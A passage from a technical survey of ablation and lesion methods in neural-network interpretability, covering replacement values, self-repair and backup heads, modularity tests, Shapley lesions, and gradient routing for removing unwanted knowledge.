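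İşcan also rebuilt 12 of the experiment's prompts, and all of them matched their stored hashes. This verifies the model's inputs, but it isn't evidence that switching the adapter off restores the outputs. İşcan describes all these checks as "records of failed refutation, not proofs". Comparing generated text is less strict than comparing logits, because a small change in the logits may not change any of the tokens the model picks. A program can run to 512 tokens, so a leak has many chances to change one, but comparing logits directly could detect it at the first token.

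## What a change in behaviour after a lesion measures

Researchers who lesion a component usually have no earlier checkpoint to compare with. They run the finished network on a task with and without the component and treat the drop in performance as a measure of how much the network needs it, which is claim (b). If P is a performance score, such as accuracy or the average margin, then

damage = P(intact network) − P(ablated network)

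This number is too large if the replacement value disrupts the later layers more than losing the component's information would, and too small if other components make up for the loss.

A change in behaviour after a lesion also means little if the code removes the wrong thing. An attention layer in GPT-2 mixes the outputs of its 12 heads before adding them to the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a natural way to code a head ablation, which is to zero some of the layer's output channels after this mixing. By then, every channel contains something from every head. On a copying task in the smallest GPT-2, the damage scores from this code correlated at only 0.057 with those from code that zeroed each head before the mixing, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

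### Lost information and added shock

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a component's output into two parts:

c(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is its output on prompt x minus that average. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ, while zero ablation removes both.

Losing μ can do a lot of harm, because the later layers were trained with μ always present. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. Suppose a head writes 11 into the stream when the opening quote is double and 9 when it is single. A later layer subtracts 10 and uses the result as the double quote's lead over the single quote, so the lead is +1 or −1 and the network is always right. Half the prompts need a double quote and half need a single quote.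 The loss on each prompt is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct quote's lead over the other.

| What the later layer receives | Margin of the correct quote | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The head's real output, 11 or 9 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Zero | −10 or 10 | 5.00 |
| The mean, 10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The head's output on a random prompt | −1 or 1 | 0.81 |

All three ablations stop the later layer from receiving any information about the quote in the current prompt, but the loss under zero ablation is about seven times the loss under mean ablation. The layer never received a 0 in training, and it responds to one as it would to overwhelming evidence for a single quote. Resample ablation uses only values that the layer received in training, but half the time it supplies the value for the wrong quote.

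*Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of something misleading, such as another prompt's answer or a value that doesn't fit with the rest of the stream. To keep spoofing as small as possible, optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

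a* = the a that minimises E[ℒ(M(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the intact network's output on input x, and M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a. The loss ℒ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over the task's inputs. The best constant, a*, has no direct formula, so the search for it starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. In the quote example, a* is 10, the same as the mean, but in a real network a* can be far from the mean.

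On average, no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage than a*. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can have a lower average loss than a*, the best constant. Resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random for each prompt, and the average loss over many constants can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Since a* also carries no information about the particular input, any extra damage from another such replacement must come from spoofing.

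The 2024 experiments tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), one of the most studied tasks in GPT-2. The network must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once, here Mary. For the median head or MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

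Zero ablation also ranked the components differently. The experimenters made a reference ranking by replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The ranking from optimal ablation correlated with this reference at 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A researcher who used zero ablation to find the most important heads could therefore have picked the wrong ones.

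Optimal ablation can still include some spoofing, because any constant, even a*, may convey information to the later layers. The constant is also fitted to the task, so it can supply anything that the component contributes equally on every prompt, and the test can miss that contribution.

Later experiments don't all find such large differences between replacement values. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B, selected for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% when the heads were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means, both far more than the drop of about 6% from removing five random heads.

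*Through the Looking Glass* reports similar agreement when researchers remove the components behind a prediction, with zero, mean and resample ablation differing by no more than seven points. When the researchers instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, the network still made the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampled values. Zeros can overstate how well a circuit works because they delete all the components that lowered the correct token's logit, which can then end up higher than in the intact network.

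The choice of replacement also affects how well automated methods do in tests. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), several gradient-based methods for ranking components did well when the test swapped in values from another input, but much worse when it used zeros. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use mean ablation for their main comparisons and repeat one of them with zeros, because circuit results can depend on the replacement value. This seems a sensible default, since if two replacements give very different results, the measured damage depends partly on the replacement.

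### When the replacement changes the task

Zero and resample ablation can disagree without either being wrong. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* with a tiny transformer called X-Proportion. A compiler produced its weights directly from a short program, so researchers know exactly how it works. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

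One edge in this network runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The network uses this edge only for each token's position. Positions are the same in every string, so if a researcher replaces the edge's value with its value on another string (resample ablation), the head still receives the right positions and the output doesn't change. If the researcher replaces the value with zero (zero ablation), the head loses the positions and the network fails. The edge is therefore unnecessary under resample ablation but necessary under zero ablation.

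An earlier study treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit and graded three search algorithms against them, although the algorithms relied on resampling or approximations to it. The algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. When they were all made to work with edges and graded against the edges needed under resampling, each recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues, who ran this second comparison, conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Researchers should use zeros if they count working out the positions as part of the task, and resample if they take the positions for granted.

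In an invented example, a component writes g = 1 on every input, which switches on a frozen quote-closing head. Zeroing the component destroys the behaviour, but mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace its output with the same 1 and so do no damage. Both results are correct. The first shows that the network needs the component's output, and the second shows that this output carries no information about the current prompt, so a report needs to include both.

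Miller and colleagues also retested a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for the IOI task. The earlier researchers had ablated everything outside the circuit and found that the network kept 87% of its preference for the right name over the wrong one. This score changed a lot when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole components, used resampled activations instead of averages, or ablated at every position in the text. With edge ablation at selected positions, which best matched the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit was the same each time, so a score means little unless researchers state how they did the test.

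### How other components make up for the loss

A behaviour can survive a lesion because a redundant route already in the network, such as the old attention head in the invented example, keeps working as before. In self-repair, by contrast, other components change their outputs when researchers ablate one component, which offsets some of the ablation's effect.

Researchers first described self-repair in detail in 2023, while studying how GPT-2 performs the IOI task. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed them, other heads began to do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers lowers the correct name's margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9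 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Also in 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between the layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda attributed some of the compensation to the final layer normalisation. Removing a contribution can shrink the stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains. They attributed another part to a few neurons in late layers that normally erase some of what an earlier head writes, and so erase less once that head is gone. They thought self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

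Backups are hard to find by ablating one component at a time. Suppose a main component writes A = 1 and its backup writes 1 − A. In the intact network the backup writes 0, so zeroing it changes nothing. If a researcher removes the main component, setting A to 0, the backup writes 1. Before that removal, the backup behaves exactly like a useless component that always writes 0. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network.

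To solve this, they measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They score the ranking by how often it places a known backup above another head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. As a control, they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the output. The score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to losing the name movers.

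Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the loss other components make up. They removed the heads that retrieve the correct name in IOI prompts and compared two quantities: the direct contribution that those heads had made to the correct name's margin, and the amount by which the margin actually fell. The gap between them is the repair, which they split exactly into three terms:

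repair = suppression released + change in all other components + effect of normalisation

The first term comes from heads that lower the logit of whatever name the network is about to predict. When a lesion weakens the signal for that name, these heads suppress it less. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the repair restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation.

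The amount of repair depended strongly on the size of the network. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each, they removed heads that had contributed 0.5 logits to the margin. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the repair was 0.55 logits, so the margin rose by 0.05. In the largest, with 12 billion, the margin fell by 0.38. A researcher who looked only at the damage would conclude that the heads in the small model were useless or slightly harmful, although they had contributed as much as the heads in the large one.

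### Every ablation as a dose

Ablation changes no weights, so in one sense a network's response to it must exist in advance. But the other components might switch on only when a signal disappears, or they might respond to its strength all the time. A single ablation can't distinguish these possibilities, because it compares only two strengths of the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal gradually instead.

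They asked four instruction-tuned language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. They then set the core's activation to chosen values and measured how other parts of the network responded.

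Let a be the core's activation on a prompt, and m the midpoint between that activation and the one on the partner prompt. Replacing a with a value v gives a dose

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged. A dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint, where it no longer favours either answer. A dose of −1 gives it the value from the partner prompt, so it signals the opposite answer at full strength.

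The same scale applies to the quote example, where the head writes 11 or 9 and the midpoint is 10. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0, and resampling gives 1 or −1. Zero ablation gives −10 on prompts that need a double quote and +10 on prompts that need a single quote. Mean ablation doesn't always give a dose of 0, though. If the head wrote 11.5 on one prompt and 10.5 on its partner, replacing 11.5 with an overall mean of 10 would give a dose of −2, twice as strong as a full reversal. So a standard ablation applies a different dose to each prompt, and the researcher doesn't choose any of them.

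To measure a later unit's contribution E at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced that unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the correct answer's margin fell. A positive E means that the unit supports the correct answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Across doses from 1 to −1, they found that E roughly follows a straight line:

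E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. Suppose a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact network it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the correct answer. When the core's signal is gone, it contributes 1. A researcher who compared only these two values would see a rise of 3 logits that looks like compensation for the lesion, but the unit follows the same rule in both cases.

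Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). To test the line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted it to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions had an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The typical error was 9% of the range of the unit's contribution.

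They take this as evidence that self-repair is the release of opposition that existed before any lesion. The gradual response counts against a sudden switch, at least for these units. But a unit can follow the law without having opposed the answer beforehand. For example, a unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes exactly 0 in the intact network and 0.5 when the core is neutral, which also makes it a dormant backup of the kind that Gong and colleagues describe. Some of the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested contributed nothing measurable in the intact network. The evidence therefore supports a fixed sensitivity to the core better than it supports active opposition in every case.

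The 68 units were also counted for having a clear slope, which is a weaker result than showing that each one responds linearly. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might have predicted them equally well. The fit needed separate constants for true and false statements, and without them the line failed to predict the held-out doses in one of the four models. The response levels off below a dose of −1, so the linear fit holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and a zero ablation can be equivalent to a dose well outside that range.

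All of this concerns one task, with a one-word answer at one position. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because they promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other units. On the IOI task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three are unexplained. In the accounting by Gupta and colleagues, the released suppression was clearly existing opposition, because they could measure it in the intact network. The larger share from other components might also be released opposition, but it is a sum of many changes, and its size doesn't show what each component was doing before the lesion.

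### Looking for a backup circuit

Another way to look for compensation is to delete a circuit and search for a new one in what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task in which the verb determines whether a person or a thing should come next. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a word like "engineer" fits, while after "The bridge was flooded by the", "storm" fits better. They found circuits for the task in four models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Gemma 3 4B.

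They ablated an edge by giving it the value it had on the partner sentence. A score of 1 means the network still responds as it does to the original sentence, and 0 means it responds as it does to the partner. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered the score to between 0.014 and 0.056. As a control, they ablated 100 random sets of 20 edges in each model, drawn from the edges ranked 21 to 200. Ablating even the most damaging of these sets left a score of about 0.75. The top 20 edges therefore matter far more than other highly ranked edges.

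Punzo and colleagues then deleted the 20 edges and ran the search again on the rest of the network. The best new circuit scored between 0.016 and 0.056. When they deleted the whole original circuit, no new circuit scored above 0.0005. They found no strong backup in any of the four models.

The search adds limited evidence beyond the damage test, because the rest of the network was still running during that test and a working backup would already have kept the score up. The search could have found something new only if other components had been cancelling out the backup's effect. In three of the four models, the best score after the search was within about 0.002 of the damage-test score, and in GPT-2 it was only 0.01 higher. The random sets also controlled only for the damage, not for the search.

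Punzo and colleagues accept that a backup might appear with a different measure, different sentences or a much larger and more scattered set of edges. One of the highest-scoring edges in their circuits also runs from the embedding to the first MLP layer, and cutting an edge that early could deprive both the original circuit and any backup of information about the verb. The result is therefore good evidence that these networks can't do the task without the edges that were cut, but weaker evidence that the later layers have only one way of doing it.

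### Why zero suits the identity

The lesion identity compares two lesioned networks, and the shock and any compensation are the same in both, so none of these problems affects it. A damage score compares a lesioned network with an intact one, so the shock and any compensation affect only the lesioned one.

The replacements that measure importance better are generally unsuitable for the identity, because the mean, the resampled value and the optimal constant can all change when the trained weights do. A mean stored before training would stay fixed, but it might no longer be close to the component's average output after training, and would then have the same weakness as zero.

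A researcher should run separate ablations to find out whether training built a bypass and how much the network needs the component. Setting the component's output to zero is enough to test for a bypass. To measure how much the network needs the component, the researcher should compare at least two replacements for its output, ablate random components of the same kind and size as a control, and repeat the measurement with any suspected backups also removed.

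## What lesions show about modularity

Claim (c), that a component is a module for quote closing, is about a pattern across several components and tasks. Neuropsychologists test for such a pattern by looking for a double dissociation, in which removing component A harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing component B does the reverse.

In this invented example, an intact network scores 98% on both quote closing and bracket closing, and guessing would score 50% on either.

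| Component removed | Quote closing | Bracket closing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 95% |
| B | 96% | 57% |

A researcher who removed A and tested only quote closing could not tell from the 55% score whether A is specific to quotes. A might instead keep track of positions in the text, which both tasks need. Bracket closing would then fail too, so testing brackets rules this out. But both tasks might still depend on one shared resource, with quote closing failing when less than 80% of it is left and bracket closing failing only below 30%. If removing A halves the resource, quote closing fails and bracket closing still works, although A does nothing special for quotes. The results for B rule this out too, because a lesion that left too little of the resource for brackets would also leave too little for quotes.

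Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* cites 1993 simulations in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced one by varying the amount of damage to a network without separate modules.

The researcher should also control for the size of the lesion. If A consists of 2,000 neurons, this means removing several random sets of 2,000 neurons from the same layers. If these random lesions leave quote closing at about 57% and bracket closing at about 94%, quote closing is fragile under any damage of that size, and removing A does no more harm than removing random neurons. If both tasks instead stay near 98%, the damage came from removing A's neurons in particular.

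### Clusters in image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for specialised groups of neurons in ordinary image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, linking two neurons strongly if the weight between them was large or, in another version, if their activations were closely correlated. An algorithm divided the graph into clusters of strongly linked neurons. They then removed each cluster's neurons, one layer at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

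Lesioning a cluster caused unusually large damage more often than chance would predict, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group. Hod and colleagues scored importance from 0 to 2, where 1 means as much damage as the average random group. Clusters based on weights across the whole network averaged 1.21 in VGG-16, a large classifier, but 0.68 in a smaller one.

They also tested whether each cluster served particular classes of image, by comparing the class that lost the most accuracy with the class that lost the least. In almost every condition the clusters were no more class-specific than random groups, and often less so. Yet the neurons in a cluster did share something, because a single artificial image could excite them together more strongly than it could excite a random group. A cluster that responds to fur, for example, would help with many animal classes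 at once. A lesion test may therefore show no selectivity because the researcher's division of tasks doesn't match what the components do.

### Four kinds of task in large language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Following neuroscience, they grouped the tasks into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: 8 language tasks, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

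To find the neurons that matter for a task, they gave every MLP neuron a score:

score = (z − z′) · ∂m/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, z′ is its activation on the partner prompt, and m is the model's preference for the original answer over the partner's. The derivative measures how strongly m responds to changes in the neuron's activation. The product estimates how much m would fall if z were replaced with z′. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

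They then used the neurons from each task to lesion the model on every other task, for a total of 2,070 combinations. Each lesion replaced the neurons' activations with the values they took on the partner prompt of the task being tested. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
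|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is the crossed pattern of a double dissociation, repeated over many tasks. On average across all pairs, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. Formal reasoning strongly influences the within-domain average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 pairs, and some of those tasks are very similar, such as adding two numbers and adding three. If the four domains count equally, the within-domain loss is about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

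The lesions compared here are equal in size, but the controls are neurons from other domains instead of random neurons. This is arguably a stricter test of selectivity, because random neurons might do almost nothing, whereas each set from another domain is important for its own task.

Han and colleagues repeated the lesions in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with mean and zero ablation. Like the original method, which used values from the partner prompt, both did more damage within the domain than outside it in every domain. But the amount of damage varied widely. For formal reasoning, the within-domain loss was 32.9 points with values from the partner prompt, 8.0 with means and 6.2 with zeros. Han and colleagues expected the first figure to be the largest, because values from the partner prompt also push the model towards the wrong answer. The selectivity therefore looks robust, but the 25.9-point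 figure is a poor guide to how much these tasks depend on their neurons.

The separation between domains also weakens as the lesion grows. In the same model, removing the top 0.05% of neurons did about 13 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. Removing the top 5% caused losses of 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it, a ratio of 2.6. Specialisation seems to be concentrated in a few neurons, with many others shared by several domains.

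The neurons that tasks share might also reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning, because tasks in the same domain use similar words. Han and colleagues ran their analysis of overlapping neurons on the smallest GPT-2, which can handle most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. In the large models, grouping tasks by shared neurons also recovered the four domains much better than grouping them by prompt similarity.

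The method could still have missed components that the domains share. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, and they left out attention heads. Neurons that help interpret the question earlier in the prompt could support all four domains without entering the comparison. The small effect of the language neurons on reasoning therefore doesn't show that the models can reason without processing language.

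### Different symptoms from different weights

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, and it can take many forms. Two 2026 studies used its symptoms to describe lesioned language models.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* covers five models with about 1 billion parameters each. The experimenters zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix of a single layer, and collected 112,426 outputs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for symptoms such as unclear meaning, repetition and missing function words. The two kinds of lesion did similar amounts of harm. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage.

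The mixture of symptoms differed more. MLP damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage had a relatively larger effect on fluency and on the spelling-level errors that stand in for speech sounds. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom rates was 3.73 percentage points over all lesions, and 8.05 when the experimenters removed a matrix completely. The difference persisted when they matched the lesions for the total number of symptoms.

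This is good evidence that the two mechanisms contribute differently, but it is far from a double dissociation. Both kinds of damage caused much the same symptoms, at rates that differed by a few points, and neither destroyed an ability that the other left intact. The effect also depends on model size. Removing a matrix from a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms.

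Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, looked for components linked to two forms of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and drop much of the grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often without clear meaning. The researchers trained copies of a model on transcripts of each kind of speech and ranked components by how much they contributed to that training. They then lesioned the highest-ranked components for each form in the original model, up to 2% of all its components, and gave it a text version of a clinical test scored out of 100.

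Lesions guided by the rankings lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size, so the rankings identified components that matter. In a dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up doing about the same damage. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, the Wernicke lesions became more harmful than the Broca lesions.

Wang and colleagues take this gap as a sign of more localised functions in the mixture-of-experts model. But the overall score combines tests of speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so it can't show a crossed pattern. One set of components might be more important for all four, and separate results for each would be more informative. In the sample outputs, Broca lesions shortened the replies and Wernicke lesions made them less meaningful, but these are only illustrations.

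### Lesions in combination

All the experiments so far remove one component or one set of neurons at a time, which can hide a function that the tasks share. Suppose heads C and D both record where a string or bracket opened, and either one is enough for both tasks. The network could still produce the crossed results for A and B in the first table, so it would look completely modular even though both tasks depend on this shared function. Only removing C and D together would reveal that dependence.

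The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. To apply it to a network, start with every component lesioned and restore them one by one in some order. A component's contribution in that order is the rise in performance when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average of this rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [P(S with i) − P(S)]

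S is the set of components already restored when component i's turn comes, and P is the network's performance with everything else lesioned. The values for all the components add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully lesioned one.

The table compares two interchangeable heads with two heads that work only as a pair.

| Working heads | Interchangeable | Only as a pair |
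|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| C alone | 98% | 50% |
| D alone | 98% | 50% |
| Both | 98% | 98% |

When heads C and D are interchangeable, lesioning only one of them does not lower accuracy. Restoring C before D raises accuracy by 48 points, and restoring it after D adds nothing, so C's Shapley value, the average of the two gains, is 24 points. When the heads work only as a pair, lesioning either one lowers accuracy by 48 points. Restoring C before D adds nothing and restoring it after D adds 48 points, so its Shapley value is again 24. Both heads correctly receive credit in both networks, but the Shapley values don't show how the heads depend on each other.

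An interaction term does show this. It is the joint contribution of C and D minus what each contributes when the other is absent. For the interchangeable heads it is 48 − 48 − 48 = −48, and for the pair it is 48 − 0 − 0 = 48. A negative value means the heads overlap, and a positive value means they contribute more together than separately.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and joint lesions in a network of only 19 neurons. An evolutionary algorithm had designed the network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They lesioned every neuron and connection individually. For the joint lesions, they sampled 1,000 orders per element because the number of combinations doubles with each added element.

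Single lesions gave contradictory results for one neuron, node 0. Removing the neuron and all 11 of its connections barely changed the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. Shapley values, by contrast, ranked node 0 as the most important neuron and attributed its importance to that same connection.

Removing node 0's connection to itself does more harm than removing the whole neuron because of how the node is wired. Node 0 is the output neuron for doing nothing, and the network takes the action whose output neuron is most active. An input, node −4, excites node 0, while node 0's connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, node 0 becomes too active and the player freezes. If the connection from node −4 is also removed, nothing excites node 0 and normal play returns. Removing the whole neuron does no harm because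 it removes both the excitation and the inhibition.

Neurologists call this kind of recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect, first described in cats. It can make the result of a double dissociation misleading, because that test also relies on separate lesions. The self-connection appears to produce good play, but it actually stops another signal from interfering.

The smallest GPT-2 has 156 attention heads and MLP layers, which can be lesioned in about 10⁴⁷ combinations, so any Shapley estimate must rely on a tiny sample. The estimate removes components in random orders, so on average half of the others are already missing when a given component is removed. A language model with half its components zeroed may do nothing useful. In a large network, it is more practical to find candidates with single lesions and then test the combinations that a specific hypothesis predicts will matter,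 as with the backup heads for copying names in GPT-2.

### Relearning after a lesion

Lesions show which parts a network needs with its current weights. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, asked whether a network could learn to work without the missing part. They used an image network that recognises both faces and objects. For each task, they identified the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most impaired performance.

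Removing the face filters reduced face recognition from 92.54% to 30.45%. Guessing among 1,714 people would score below 0.1%, so the rest of the network still contained considerable information about faces. Miao and Dobs then retrained the network on both tasks with the face filters still switched off, and face recognition recovered fully. Performance also recovered when they permanently removed both the face filters and the object filters.

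After the network had relearned to recognise faces without its face filters, removing the object filters harmed object recognition about as much as before, so the object filters had not simply taken over face recognition. Miao and Dobs did not identify which filters had taken over, so they don't know whether a new specialised group formed or face recognition became more widely spread across the network.

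When the filters were removed only at the start and then allowed to learn again, they often returned to their old use. This tendency was stronger for the face filters when the network had to learn both tasks. The original arrangement may therefore be an efficient solution, but not the only one.

A network can thus depend on a component and still learn to do without it when retrained. The original lesion result still holds for the old weights, but recovery limits what a researcher can conclude about the task itself, because the network has other ways to do it. The lesion also affected only one late layer, so retraining could use all the face features in the earlier layers.

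Recovery was possible because Miao and Dobs left the rest of the network trainable. Freezing it would have ruled out any such bypass.

### Training for modularity

A researcher can try to put a chosen ability in a known part of a network during training and remove it afterwards, instead of searching the finished network for modules. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) did this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples.

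A network learns by computing gradients, which give the direction in which each weight should change. The computation runs backwards from the loss, and each node receives its gradient from the nodes it feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each of these backward connections by a chosen number:

g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here g(v) is the gradient at node v, and the sum runs over every node u that v feeds into. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 on a connection stops any gradient from passing back through that connection. α can differ from one example to the next, while the network's forward computation stays the same.

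Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They used the digits 0 to 4 to train only the top half of this code, and the digits 5 to 9 to train only the bottom half. They also penalised large values in the code, to discourage either half from storing unnecessary information. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the bottom half alone. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same picture each time. This is stronger evidence of separation than a drop in the network's own performance, because the new decoder could have learned to use any information about 0 to 4 left in the bottom half.

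In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the training updates for the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also became associated with "Sacramento" and "Oregon", although they had not routed the updates for those words there. They call this effect absorption. It matters for removing dangerous knowledge because no one can label every relevant document, and the chosen part of the network may absorb some of what the labels miss.

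Cloud and colleagues remove an ability by adding extra neurons to a network, routing the unwanted material to those neurons during training, then deleting them and briefly retraining the rest to repair the damage. They tried this on children's stories, treating those about forests and trees as unwanted. When they had labelled only some of the unwanted stories, the method removed the ability better than leaving the labelled stories out of training.

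Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserved some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge and sorted the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Network during the forward computation | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Complete | Reserved weights only |
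| Labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | Complete | All weights |

The treatment of wanted text prepares the network for the lesion by training the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The earlier method blocked gradients at the neurons' outputs, which still let unwanted text change some ordinary weights further on. Selective gradient masking blocks the changes to the ordinary weights directly.

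Their first test used stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The model had 64 million parameters, and in each layer they reserved 1 of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons. They then put some of the Spanish text in the unlabelled group, as an imperfect classifier might. After they removed the reserved heads and neurons, the model was worse at Spanish than one trained with the labelled Spanish filtered out, at every rate of mislabelling they tried. It was also somewhat worse at English.

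Shilov and colleagues measured leakage, meaning how much the ordinary weights learned from the mislabelled Spanish text. Leakage occurred at every size they tested, but it fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Most of the learning from unlabelled Spanish went into the reserved weights. This fits the idea that once those weights handle Spanish well, further Spanish text mainly adjusts them. It is uncertain whether the trend continues in larger models, because their largest model is nearly 2,000 times smaller than the largest that Han and colleagues tested.

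In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They compared it with one model trained without the biology articles and another trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of performance on the remaining topics, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either kind of filtering did. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

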